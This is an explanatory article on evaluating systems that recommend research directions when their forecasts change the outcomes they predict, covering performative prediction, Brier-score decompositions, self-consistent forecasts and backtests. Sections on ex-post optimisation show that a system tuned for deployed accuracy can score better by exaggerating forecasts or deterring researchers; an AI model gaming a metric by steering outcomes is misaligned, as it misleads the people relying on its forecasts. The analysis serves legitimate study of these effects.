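# How to evaluate systems that recommend research directions when their recommendations change the outcomes they predict

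## What are these systems, and how can they change what they predict?

A research recommender is a computer system that forecasts how research directions will turn out and suggests which to pursue. A direction may be a broad topic or a single hypothesis, such as that a material has a certain electrical property. The forecasts rest mostly on patterns in published papers, such as which concepts occur together, which papers attract citations, and who has worked with whom. Information scientists were already searching the literature for overlooked connections in the 1980s. Researchers now have far more data and large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can write a full research proposal.

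Khosrowi (2026), in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, calls these programs "predictive discovery and recommender systems" and distinguishes them from better-known uses of machine learning in science. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which people had already decided were worth knowing. A research recommender helps people decide what to study in the first place. Its builders hope it will find connections that specialists miss, since nobody can keep up with the volume of papers any more.

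This change of role makes such systems hard to evaluate. Researchers who read that a topic is about to flourish can move into it, and the forecast then comes true at least partly because someone made it. A weather forecast has no such effect on the weather. A high accuracy score for a research forecast may therefore reflect foresight, influence or both, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

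### Systems that propose ideas and systems that forecast discoveries

Khosrowi describes two families of systems. One generates research ideas, and his main example is SciMuse, which Gu and Krenn built in 2024 around a large language model. They asked 110 research group leaders, most of them from Germany's Max Planck Society, to rate how interesting they found about 4,400 of its suggestions. Nearly a quarter of the suggestions scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Gu and Krenn then used the scores to train two more systems that predict how interesting an expert would find a new idea, for when asking experts costs too much.

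The other family forecasts discoveries and trends. Science4Cast, a competition that Krenn and colleagues described in 2023, uses a network of concepts from artificial intelligence research that grows as new papers bring concepts together. Each competing system takes the network as it stood at some date and predicts which unconnected pairs will be connected a few years later. "Generative adversarial networks" and "image synthesis" would be such a pair.

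Developers have turned these forecasts into advice in opposite ways. Krenn and colleagues regard predicting what scientists will work on as a first step towards suggesting topics to them. Sourati and Evans (2023) model which researchers have the background and collaborators to arrive at a given hypothesis, and they use the model partly to recommend promising hypotheses that nobody is well placed to reach. A high probability that someone will pursue a direction counts in its favour under the first approach and against it under the second.

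### How far people use them

Nobody seems to know how many scientists rely on these systems. In a spring 2026 preprint, Khosrowi calls adoption "largely speculative" for now, despite investment by Google Research and others.

More recent information comes from inside AI companies, but it concerns general coding agents (programs that write and run code for a researcher) and only briefly covers the choice of research directions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states, "People still set our research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue". The company also sorted its agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is weak evidence about the agents' influence, because it measures the volume of text, and one sentence of advice can redirect a year of work.

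OpenAI returned to the subject on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which reported that agents now completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. But the company maintained that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that the company's researchers still think they choose promising directions better than the agents do, though one doubted that the advantage would last.

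The boundary is already becoming less clear in places. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that researchers working on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released the same day, had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One researcher said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Anthropic, a rival laboratory, gives a similar general picture. According to The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising while people keep control of direction.

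These are the companies' own descriptions of themselves. None of the figures measures uptake, meaning how often a researcher or funder pursued a direction after seeing a system forecast or recommend it.

### Three things to predict

"The fate of a research direction" can mean at least three things, and a system may predict any of them:

- whether anyone will pursue the direction;
- whether it will succeed if someone does;
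- how other people will receive the result, for example in citations or expert ratings.

Real targets often blend these. A new link in the Science4Cast network reflects both pursuit and some success, because it appears only after somebody has worked on the pair and got far enough to publish. Whether a compound binds to a given protein is a matter of success. The scores predicted by Gu and Krenn's later systems measure reception. Another of their projects also predicts reception, by forecasting which never-combined pairs of concepts will be highly cited.

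### Predictions that act on their targets

A performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace concern about such predictions to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that invalidated it.

Predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, and medicine has clear examples of both. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. Hospitals also use models that estimate whether a discharged patient will soon be readmitted. A high estimate can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, which makes the prediction wrong.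 If evaluators only count correct predictions, they credit the mortality model for a death that treatment might have prevented and penalize the readmission model for a prediction that helped the patient.

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts only if people who could act on the forecast see it. This condition is called exposure. The steering effect is the difference between what happens with exposure and what would have happened without it.

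Pursuit is probably the easiest of the three targets to influence. Khosrowi lists what decides whether researchers combine two ideas in a paper: how well current theory connects the ideas, how visible the existing work is, what funding panels favour, how much money and power the interested researchers have, and whether they know one another. A published forecast can affect several of these at once. It introduces the pair to groups who would never have thought of it, and a funding panel that has read the forecast may consider an application on the subject timely.

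Success depends partly on facts of nature that a forecast cannot change, such as whether a material is ferroelectric (able to hold an electric polarisation that a field can reverse). But exposure to the forecast can change whether anyone discovers those facts. Suppose that each laboratory that tries has a 20% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. If a favourable forecast increases the number of laboratories from one to five, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 20% to $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, although the problem is no easier. A discouraging forecast can leave the direction to a single underfunded attempt, whose failure then seems to confirm the forecast.

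Recommendations may also change how papers are received. If they draw more researchers to a topic, more people are available to cite each paper on it. Reviewers who have read that a topic will be influential might judge a manuscript on it more generously, or might expect more of it and be disappointed. These mechanisms are plausible, but they remain conjecture for research recommenders, whose effects Khosrowi describes as "under-evidenced".

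### Following the forecast or avoiding it

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because researchers can respond to the same forecast in opposite ways. They can invest in the work it marks as likely or promising, or they can avoid that work because they expect more rivals there and think credit for being first will be easier to win elsewhere. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example of a self-negating forecast in which a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. Similarly, a forecast that a topic will be busy could drive researchers away from it.

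The two responses can also cancel out in the total number of laboratories. Suppose ten laboratories would have worked on a topic, but a forecast of rapid growth persuades six others to join and six of the ten to leave. The topic still has ten laboratories, so anyone counting them would conclude that the forecast had no effect, even though twelve laboratories changed their plans and some of the people doing the work are different.

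### Where the influence can lead

Khosrowi sorts the possible consequences by imagining a map of all possible discoveries, with a line dividing the directions worth pursuing from the rest. He calls how much a direction deserves pursuit its "pursuitworthiness" and assumes, for the sake of argument, that people could agree on a measure of it. Two overlapping regions lie across the map. H contains the discoveries that human investigators would reach without the system, and M contains those they can reach with it. Khosrowi identifies five effects by comparing the two regions.

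| Effect | Pursued without the system? | Pursued with the system? | Worth pursuing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Yes | Yes, sooner | Left open |
| Expansion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misdirection | No | Yes | No |
| Foreclosure | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prevention | Yes | No | No |

The preprint places prevention in the part of the map that only M covers. By Khosrowi's definitions, it belongs in the part that only H covers, because it concerns efforts that people would have made without the system. The table therefore puts it there.

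Foreclosure is the least visible of the five because no one has a record of the projects that were never pursued. A system that learns from past papers may be unable to propose certain directions, and researchers who come to rely on it may stop looking for them. Acceleration is a benefit only if the research that people would have done anyway was worth doing, which Khosrowi treats as an assumption that needs defending.

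He also points out that developers want both to speed up research already on its way and to open up research that would otherwise not happen, and that these goals can conflict. A system may excel at the first by steering everyone toward familiar lines of research. He complains that the existing literature rarely states which of the five effects a system is supposed to have, or how its developers would notice the unwanted ones.

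### Why success before and after release means different things

Developers normally support their claims with a backtest. They train a system on papers up to a certain date and have it predict later events that have already happened. The predictions could not have influenced those events because they were made afterwards. Khosrowi reasons that if the system does well, it must have learned something real about how researchers choose their problems or about the subject matter itself, such as a property of a material that earlier papers implied but no one had tested.

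Such a result supports the fairly narrow claim that the system is a promising tool for acceleration. The record contains only what people discovered without the system's help, so every correct prediction lies where M and H overlap. The result does not demonstrate expansion, because a direction that nobody pursued left no outcome to check, and it cannot reveal foreclosure.

Once researchers use the system, its accuracy depends both on how well it models science and on its power to bring about what it predicts. For example, two hypothetical systems might each name ten directions, eight of which researchers take up within three years. Both systems score 80%, even if researchers would have pursued all eight of the first system's directions without it but only two of the second's, and took up the other six because of the forecast. The second system's score would also be the same whether those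 six extra directions were expansion or misdirection.

To tell the two systems apart, evaluators would need to know what researchers would have done had they never seen the forecasts. After release, evaluators can't observe this directly, because those researchers have been reading the forecasts too. Khosrowi concludes that evaluation may require, at the very least, sophisticated experiments.

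## What does accuracy mean once researchers act on a prediction?

Suppose a research recommender, System A, publishes forecasts for 100 directions, giving each a 70% chance that somebody will pursue it within three years. Researchers pursue 70 of the directions after seeing the forecasts, but would have pursued only 40 otherwise. System B publishes the same forecast for 100 other directions, 70 of which researchers would have pursued anyway. After three years, the two systems have identical records, with 70 of 100 directions pursued.

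The usual score for forecasts like these is the mean squared error, or Brier score. It is the average, over all directions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if someone pursued the direction and 0 if nobody did. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is always certain and wrong. Forecasting 50% for every direction always scores 0.25.

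When researchers pursue 70 of the 100 directions, each of those has a squared error of $(1-0.7)^2 = 0.09$ and each of the other 30 has a squared error of $(0-0.7)^2 = 0.49$, so the average is 0.21. When they pursue only 40, the average is 0.33. The 0.33 measures System A's unexposed accuracy, which is how well its forecasts match outcomes that the forecasts could not have influenced. The 0.21 measures its deployed accuracy, which is how well its forecasts match outcomes after people have seen the forecasts and acted on them.

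| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions pursued without exposure | 40 | 70 |
| Directions pursued with exposure | 70 | 70 |
| Brier score, unexposed | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Brier score, deployed | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Change due to exposure | −0.12 | 0 |

If nobody had been listening, System A would have done better to forecast 50% for everything.

### Splitting the loss in two

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give a general formula for this comparison. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed source, whatever the model predicts. They replace this assumption with a distribution map, written $\mathcal{D}$, which assigns to each model the distribution of outcomes that would follow if someone deployed it. The loss after deployment then splits into two parts:

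$$PR(\theta) = R(\phi, \theta) + \big(R(\theta, \theta) - R(\phi, \theta)\big)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta$ is the new model, and $\phi$ is whatever people used before it. For a recommender's first release, $\phi$ means no recommender at all.
- $R(\phi, \theta)$ is the average loss of the new model's forecasts on the outcomes that arise under $\phi$. In full, it is $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi)}\,\ell(\theta; z)$. Here $z$ is a single case (a direction's features and its outcome), $\ell(\theta; z)$ is the loss on that case, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases from the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$.
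- $R(\theta, \theta)$ is the average loss of the same forecasts on the outcomes that the new model itself brings about. This is also $PR(\theta)$, the "performative risk".

For System A, the equation reads $0.21 = 0.33 + (0.21 - 0.33)$. The bracket, which comes to −0.12, is the steering term.

The equation is a tautology, as Hardt and colleagues note, but it is still useful because evaluators can estimate $R(\phi, \theta)$ from data that predate the new model. The bracketed term is harder to estimate because it compares outcomes with and without the new model, and only the former can be observed after release. The meaning of the split also depends on $\phi$. If a developer tests version 2 of a recommender on papers from the years when everyone was reading version 1, $R(\phi, \theta)$ already includes the influence of version 1 and so does not measure unexposed accuracy.

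The steering term is easy to confuse with the steering effect. For System A, the steering effect is 30 extra directions pursued, and the steering term is the resulting change in its score. When a direction with forecast $p$ goes from unpursued to pursued, its squared error changes from $p^2$ to $(1-p)^2$, a difference of $1-2p$. At a forecast of 0.7, the difference is −0.4 per direction, so 30 such changes among 100 directions change the average by −0.12. At 0.5, the difference is zero, however many researchers change their plans. Below 0.5, the score gets worse when a forecast leads researchers to pursue a direction. A steering term near zero therefore does not prove that a system had no effect on what researchers pursued.

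### How much can a system gain by steering?

A developer can aim for a low loss in two ways, which Hardt and colleagues call ex-ante and ex-post optimization. In ex-ante optimization, the developer trains the model on existing data and treats those data as fixed. In ex-post optimization, the developer looks for the model with the lowest loss after deployment, taking into account the model's own effect on the outcomes. In their running example, a video platform could reward creators for consistency so that viewing becomes easier to predict.

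To apply this to System A, we need to know how researchers respond to different forecasts. A response function gives the chance of the outcome for every forecast that the system might publish. Let the chance of pursuit for each direction be

$$g(p) = 0.35 + 0.5p$$

when the published forecast is $p$. Every ten extra percentage points in the forecast then bring five more points of pursuit. If the system publishes nothing, the chance is 0.40, as before. The numbers are invented, since there seem to be no measurements of how researchers respond to such forecasts.

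An ex-ante developer looks at the unexposed record and forecasts 40%. Publishing that number raises pursuit to 55%, and the deployed Brier score is 0.27. An ex-post developer instead works out the deployed score for every possible forecast:

$$p^2 + g(p)(1-2p) = 0.35 - 0.2p$$

The Brier score keeps falling as the forecast rises, so the best-scoring choice is to forecast 100% for every direction. Researchers then pursue 85 of the 100, and the Brier score is 0.15. That is better than the 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, even though the 70% forecast was exactly right and the 100% forecast is too high. A developer who tuned the system only for deployed accuracy would end up exaggerating without meaning to mislead anyone.

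Hardt and colleagues measure the scope for such gains by "performative power":

$$P = \sup_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\,\big[d(z_i, z_i^f)\big]$$

Performative power is the largest average change in outcomes that the system could cause. $N$ is the number of participants, here the 100 directions, and $f$ is any action open to the system, here any set of forecasts it could publish. $z_i$ is the outcome for direction $i$ as things stand, and $z_i^f$ is what that outcome would be under action $f$. The distance between them, $d$, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance, and sup, the supremum, is the largest value over all possible actions.

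System A could raise the number of directions researchers pursue from 40 to 85, so its performative power is 0.45, provided that its forecasts don't also discourage researchers from pursuing any of the original 40. If researchers pursue the same 70 of System B's directions whatever it publishes, its power is zero. In practice nobody could try every action, but the measured effect of any one action gives a lower bound on $P$.

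The main result is an upper bound on what steering can add:

$$PR(\theta_{SL}) \le PR(\theta_{PO}) + 4L_zP$$

Here $\theta_{SL}$ is the model that ex-ante optimization produces (SL stands for supervised learning), and $\theta_{PO}$ is the performative optimum, the best model that ex-post optimization could find. $L_z$ is the limit on how fast the loss can change as the data change, and it is at most 1 for a Brier score with yes-or-no outcomes. A system with a performative power of 0.01 could therefore improve its Brier score by no more than 0.04 through steering, so its developers might as well concentrate on learning from the record. For System A the bound is 1.8, which is no help because a Brier score cannot exceed 1. The true gap is 0.12, the difference between 0.27 and 0.15. The bound can thus show that a weak system has little to gain from steering, but it is of little use for powerful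 systems.

Hardt and colleagues also studied a simple market in which people adapt to a company's predictions. A company has the most power when it is a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each user, and it can have none when two companies offer perfect substitutes. By analogy, a recommender that every funding panel reads would have more power than one of several rivals. But competition might restrain research recommenders less than this suggests, because systems that learn from the same papers could make similar forecasts and together might influence researchers almost as a single system would.

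### Forecasts that stay true after publication

System A's forecast of 70% is self-consistent, meaning that it equals the true probability of the outcome after publication. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Solving $p = 0.35 + 0.5p$ gives $p = 0.70$. A forecaster who published 40% would see the probability become 55%. Publishing 55% would then move it to 62.5%, and further updates would bring the forecast closer to 70%. This process is a simple case of retraining.

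Economists once seriously disputed whether self-consistent forecasts exist at all. Morgenstern, who started the dispute with an argument in 1928, believed the difficulty affected predictions about society in general, which he distinguished from predictions of natural events. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he also recognised that a monopoly forecast would have a different effect from several competing ones.

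A generation later, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied formally in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction of prices would still come true. In the same year, Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the predicted winner or, out of sympathy, to the underdog.

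Their argument requires the response function to be continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Draw a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. A self-consistent forecast is a point where the response curve meets the diagonal. At a forecast of 0 the curve cannot be below the diagonal, because no probability is negative. At a forecast of 1 it cannot be above the diagonal, because no probability exceeds 1. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere in between. (Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several quantities at once.)

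This proves that Morgenstern's pessimism was too sweeping, but a forecaster still needs to know the response function to choose which number to publish. Continuity can also fail, particularly when people act on thresholds. Suppose a funding panel wants to help neglected topics and supports every direction with a forecast below 50%. A direction has an 80% chance of being pursued with the panel's support and a 20% chance without it. Any forecast below 50% then leads to an 80% chance, and any other forecast leads to a 20% chance, so no forecast is self-consistent.

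Economists differed over how common such failures are. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a model of market exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating predictions. Recent work such as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) still starts from the possibility of failure.

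Having several self-consistent forecasts can be as much of a problem as having none. Suppose that a direction has a 10% chance of being pursued if its forecast is 40% or lower and a 90% chance if its forecast is 60% or higher, with a steady rise in between. Then 10%, 50% and 90% are all self-consistent. A forecaster who publishes either 10% or 90% will be right, with an expected Brier score of 0.09. The choice between them largely determines whether researchers pursue the direction, but accuracy gives no reason to prefer either one.

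### Calibrated forecasts can always be found

The 1954 proofs did not show how to find a self-consistent forecast when the response function is unknown. Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always efficiently find forecasts that are calibrated after publication, even if the response function has jumps. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time.

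He works in a setting that Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, introduced, in which a prediction can change a case's outcome but not its features. A school's forecast that a pupil will drop out may change whether the pupil graduates, for instance, but it cannot change the pupil's past test scores. Within this setting, Perdomo requires that

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[c(x,p)(y-p)]\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

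for every check $c$ in some chosen collection. Here $x$ stands for the features, $p$ for the forecast, $y$ for the outcome and $\varepsilon$ for the error that the evaluator will tolerate. A check might take the value 1 for directions in biology and 0 for all others, and the condition then means that forecasts for biology are right on average. A larger collection of checks makes the standard stricter.

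The method treats forecasting as a repeated game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Existing algorithms for this game keep the total error under every check small, whatever the opponent does. A population that responds to forecasts can't cause larger errors than such an opponent could. After $n$ rounds the forecaster has $n$ slightly different rules and picks one at random for each new case.

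Randomizing the forecast handles jumps in the response. With the funding panel, a forecaster could publish 49.9% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The lower number leads to a pursuit rate of 80% and the higher to 20%, so the average rate is 50%. The forecasts are therefore calibrated if we treat the two numbers as practically the same.

For research directions, this result shows what is possible more than how to achieve it. In one version of the guarantee, with ten checks and 95% confidence, the error is at most about 0.12 after 10,000 outcomes. After 100 outcomes, the guarantee is too loose to rule out any error. Real performance could be much better than these worst-case figures, but the method learns from each outcome before it issues the next forecast, and an outcome in science may take years. The setting also assumes that a forecast for one direction doesn't affect other directions,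 although directions compete for the same people and money. The features used to make forecasts may also change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes bank customers who change their payment patterns to suit a credit model, and researchers could similarly add fashionable terms to their papers.

Perdomo also shows that calibration can be worth very little. In his example, the chance of the event is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts. No single forecast matches the chance it produces, but a forecaster who mixes forecasts of 50% and just above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is then about 0.25, the worst available in this example, because these forecasts make the event about as unpredictable as a coin toss. Always forecasting 0 or always forecasting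 1 would score 0.01, because the outcome would match the forecast 99% of the time.

Perdomo calls the calibrated forecasts undesirable here because their loss is high. That judgement concerns only accuracy, and forecasts with low loss may still benefit nobody. If the event is that someone pursues a valuable direction, a system that always forecasts 0 can get an excellent Brier score by deterring researchers from the field. Kim and Perdomo address this by letting the user choose the loss. Squared error favours accurate forecasts, while a loss of $1-y$ favours forecasts that bring the outcome about, whether or not they are accurate. They show how to train one model that can serve many such goals, but their method learns from data in which predictions or decisions were assigned at random.

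### How an accurate model can do harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then keeps the therapy only for patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping.

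In an invented example, 50 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 30 of them survive six months with or without the therapy. Another 50 have fast-growing tumours, and 25 of them survive six months with the therapy but only 15 without it. Under the new policy, ten more patients die. A common measure of a model's accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The model's AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.65 because the survival rates of the two groups it distinguishes now differ more.

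Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting. The treatment, the outcome and the feature that distinguishes patients each have two possible values. Before the model is deployed, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment benefits both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUC will not fall after deployment, whether the model did well or badly on historical data. The new policy is harmful if it takes an effective treatment away from a group, or gives a group a treatment that makes it worse off. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

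Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors start giving an effective treatment to high-risk patients who previously went without, those patients' results move closer to everyone else's, which can lower the AUC. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might withdraw a model that was saving lives. Interpreting a change in AUC requires knowing whether the predicted outcome is good or bad and which patients doctors treated before they had the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European drug regulators' guidance on monitoring such models for centring on predictive performance. They would rather give a random selection of caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' results with those of other caregivers' patients.

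They also show that if a model is calibrated both on historical data and after deployment, then for each group of patients either the treatment has not changed or the change made no difference to the outcome. Such a model is useless for deciding whom to treat. Systems A and B are consistent with this result. System B is calibrated before and after exposure and changes nothing. System A is calibrated only after exposure, and its miscalibration beforehand is a sign of its influence.

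The pattern is less reliable for a real recommender because the proof concerns two groups with different forecasts, and a recommender may give many directions the same forecast. For example, it could draw researchers out of 20 of System B's directions and into 20 of the others, and 70 in 100 would still be the right forecast both times.

A research funder could repeat the hospital's mistake. Suppose it used to give every direction a small grant and now supports only those with a high predicted chance of success. If the grants helped the directions with low forecasts most, more of those directions will fail. The recommender will then separate successes from failures better than before, even though fewer directions succeed. How often this happens is unknown, because van Amsterdam and colleagues' evidence consists of proofs and simulations about patients.

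### Learning from outcomes that a forecast has shaped

A forecast can also spoil the evidence that would have corrected it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule under which doctors reserve ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. In this example, patients who have had stem-cell transplants fall below the cutoff. Without the machine, their survival may get worse. If the technology improves enough to save them, doctors won't find out, because they aren't using it on these patients.

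Acting on a forecast can make the outcome useless as evidence for it, even when the action doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change what happens, from "operative" ones, which change only how it happens. If doctors stop treating a patient because they expect death, the patient might have died anyway. In that case the forecast was right and didn't change the outcome, but the death is not evidence for it. Likewise, a research direction that loses its funding after a pessimistic forecast may have been hopeless, but a promising one would also have failed without funding.

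*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving outcomes less statistical weight if earlier predictions influenced them. This limits the damage but leaves less to learn from, and a popular recommender might soon have few uninfluenced outcomes left. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a fundamental trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In its worst case, the observed sample fulfils the predictions while the wider population defies them. The sample might be laboratories that subscribe to a recommender and follow its advice, while other laboratories avoid the topics it predicts will soon get crowded. A developer who checked the forecasts only against subscribers' papers would find them accurate and be wrong about the rest of the field.

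## What do tests on past research show?

Most of the evidence for research recommenders comes from backtests. The Science4Cast competition of 2021 shows how one works:

1. **Cut the literature at a date.** The organisers supplied the network of concepts as it stood in 2014 and again in 2017.
2. **Train.** For 2014 they also supplied a sample of unconnected pairs and revealed which ones had become connected by 2017, as *Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts* (2022) describes. A system can learn from these what a pair looks like before researchers combine it.
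3. **Predict.** The system then takes the 2017 network and estimates the chance that each unconnected pair will be connected by 2020, the task described in *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers* (2022).
4. **Score.** The organisers compare the predictions with the links that papers made in those three years.

The score measures unexposed accuracy only if nobody used the system during the test period and its training data did not contain the answers.

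Science4Cast easily meets the first condition, since its test period ended before the competition began. Newer tests, which cover 2025 and early 2026, are less certain to meet it. By then researchers were asking language models for ideas, so some of the papers a model predicts may exist because a related model suggested them. There seem to be no estimates of how many.

Failing the second condition is called data leakage. Language models are especially prone to it because their training text may include the papers they are supposed to predict. Evaluators therefore try to use only events after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, and limit its search tools to earlier papers. Even so, a journal article from 2025 may have been online as a preprint since 2023, early enough for the model to have learned from it. A question can also leak information if it includes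 an acronym coined by the discoverers, which reveals that there was a discovery.

### Which ideas will researchers combine?

Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, built the Science4Cast network from 143,000 papers and 64,719 concepts. They compared ten methods, each of which ranked 10 million unconnected pairs of concepts by how likely they were to become connected. About 1–3% of the pairs did. The best AUC (here, the chance of ranking a pair that became connected above one that did not) was about 0.93. For pairs that would appear together in at least three papers, the AUC was above 0.995. Krenn and colleagues could not explain why these pairs were so predictable.

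Popularity may be part of the answer. One of the simplest methods, which adds up the links that the two concepts already have, beat some of the machine learning methods, though never the best ones. A system can therefore get a good score largely by predicting that researchers will combine popular concepts with each other, and researchers hardly need help finding those combinations. Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that predictable links may not be surprising.

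The test also involves some hindsight. The list of concepts comes from papers up to 2020, and 1,247 of the concepts still had no links in 2019. Some of these may be on the list only because later papers used them, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known.

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, also tried to predict citations. They used 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics and a database of 21 million papers. They trained a neural network on pairs of concepts that were unconnected in 2016, using the citations those pairs had gathered by 2019. The network then predicted which of 10 million pairs unconnected in 2019 would reach a given number of citations by 2022. The AUC was above 0.9 for most of the citation thresholds they tried.

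A network with an AUC this high can still produce many false alarms. At one setting, the network flagged 83% of the pairs that reached ten citations and 10% of the pairs that didn't. The average pair received only 0.029 citations, so no more than 0.29% of pairs, or 29,000, can have reached ten. Even if that many did, the network would have flagged about 24,000 of them along with almost a million other pairs, so at most about 2% of the flagged pairs reached ten citations. But pairs at the very top of the ranking received over a thousand times as many citations as the average pair.

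A pair that nobody studies receives no citations, so this test also depends heavily on predicting which pairs researchers will study. Gu and Krenn therefore ran another test using only pairs that researchers later connected. The network had to distinguish pairs with at most five citations from pairs with at least 100, and the AUC fell to just above 0.67. Even this score may overstate the network's ability, because the test left out the pairs with citation counts in between. The network was evidently much better at predicting what researchers would study than how much it would be cited.

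### Which idea will work?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that reads descriptions of two AI research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks (standard tests). Publishing such a forecast would do little to change which of two finished methods works better.

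Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained the existing model further on examples of the task) using 6,000 pairs of ideas, with their results, from conference papers. The test set had 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff of June 2024. A search agent gave the model summaries of earlier papers. The fine-tuned system chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning.

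Wen and colleagues describe the models without fine-tuning as no better than random guessing, which may be slightly unfair because of how they scored the answers. They asked each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so guessing at random each time would have scored 25%.

Twenty-five experts in language processing also judged a smaller set of 45 pairs, with five experts judging each pair. The experts' majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system for 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 50% and 77%. The best experts on each topic, picked after the results were known, together got 27 right.

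Always choosing the newer idea might work well, because authors rarely publish a method that loses to its rivals. The system does not seem to have achieved the main result this way, because it was about equally accurate when the older idea won. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the description of the losing idea did not lead the system to choose that idea.

The test that best guarded against leakage used ideas that had never been online. Researchers in an earlier study had spent an average of 103 hours on each idea to find out whether it worked. Wen and colleagues paired these ideas with existing methods, and the system picked the better one in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues don't report the score for always choosing the existing method, which could be above 50% if most new ideas fail. The result is encouraging,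 but 33 pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Can a model anticipate the next paper?

Other tests ask a language model to write a proposal and compare it with later papers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, introduced the Future Alignment Score for this purpose:

$$FAS(\hat{P}) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{R}_{10}(\hat{P})} s(\hat{P}, p)$$

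The set $\mathcal{R}_{10}(\hat{P})$ contains the ten later papers whose text is most similar to the proposal $\hat{P}$. A second language model rates how well the proposal matches each paper $p$ in the set, written $s(\hat{P}, p)$, and only the highest rating counts.

Wang and colleagues trained models on machine learning papers from 2024 and tested them on 819 cases from 2025. The largest improvement was from 63.0 to 69.7 (apparently out of 100). Experts compared the improved model's proposals with proposals derived from published papers. In 60 comparisons, they preferred each kind 25 times and called ten ties. Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent carry out two of the high-scoring proposals. One, a new way of prompting a language model, improved accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 4.17%.

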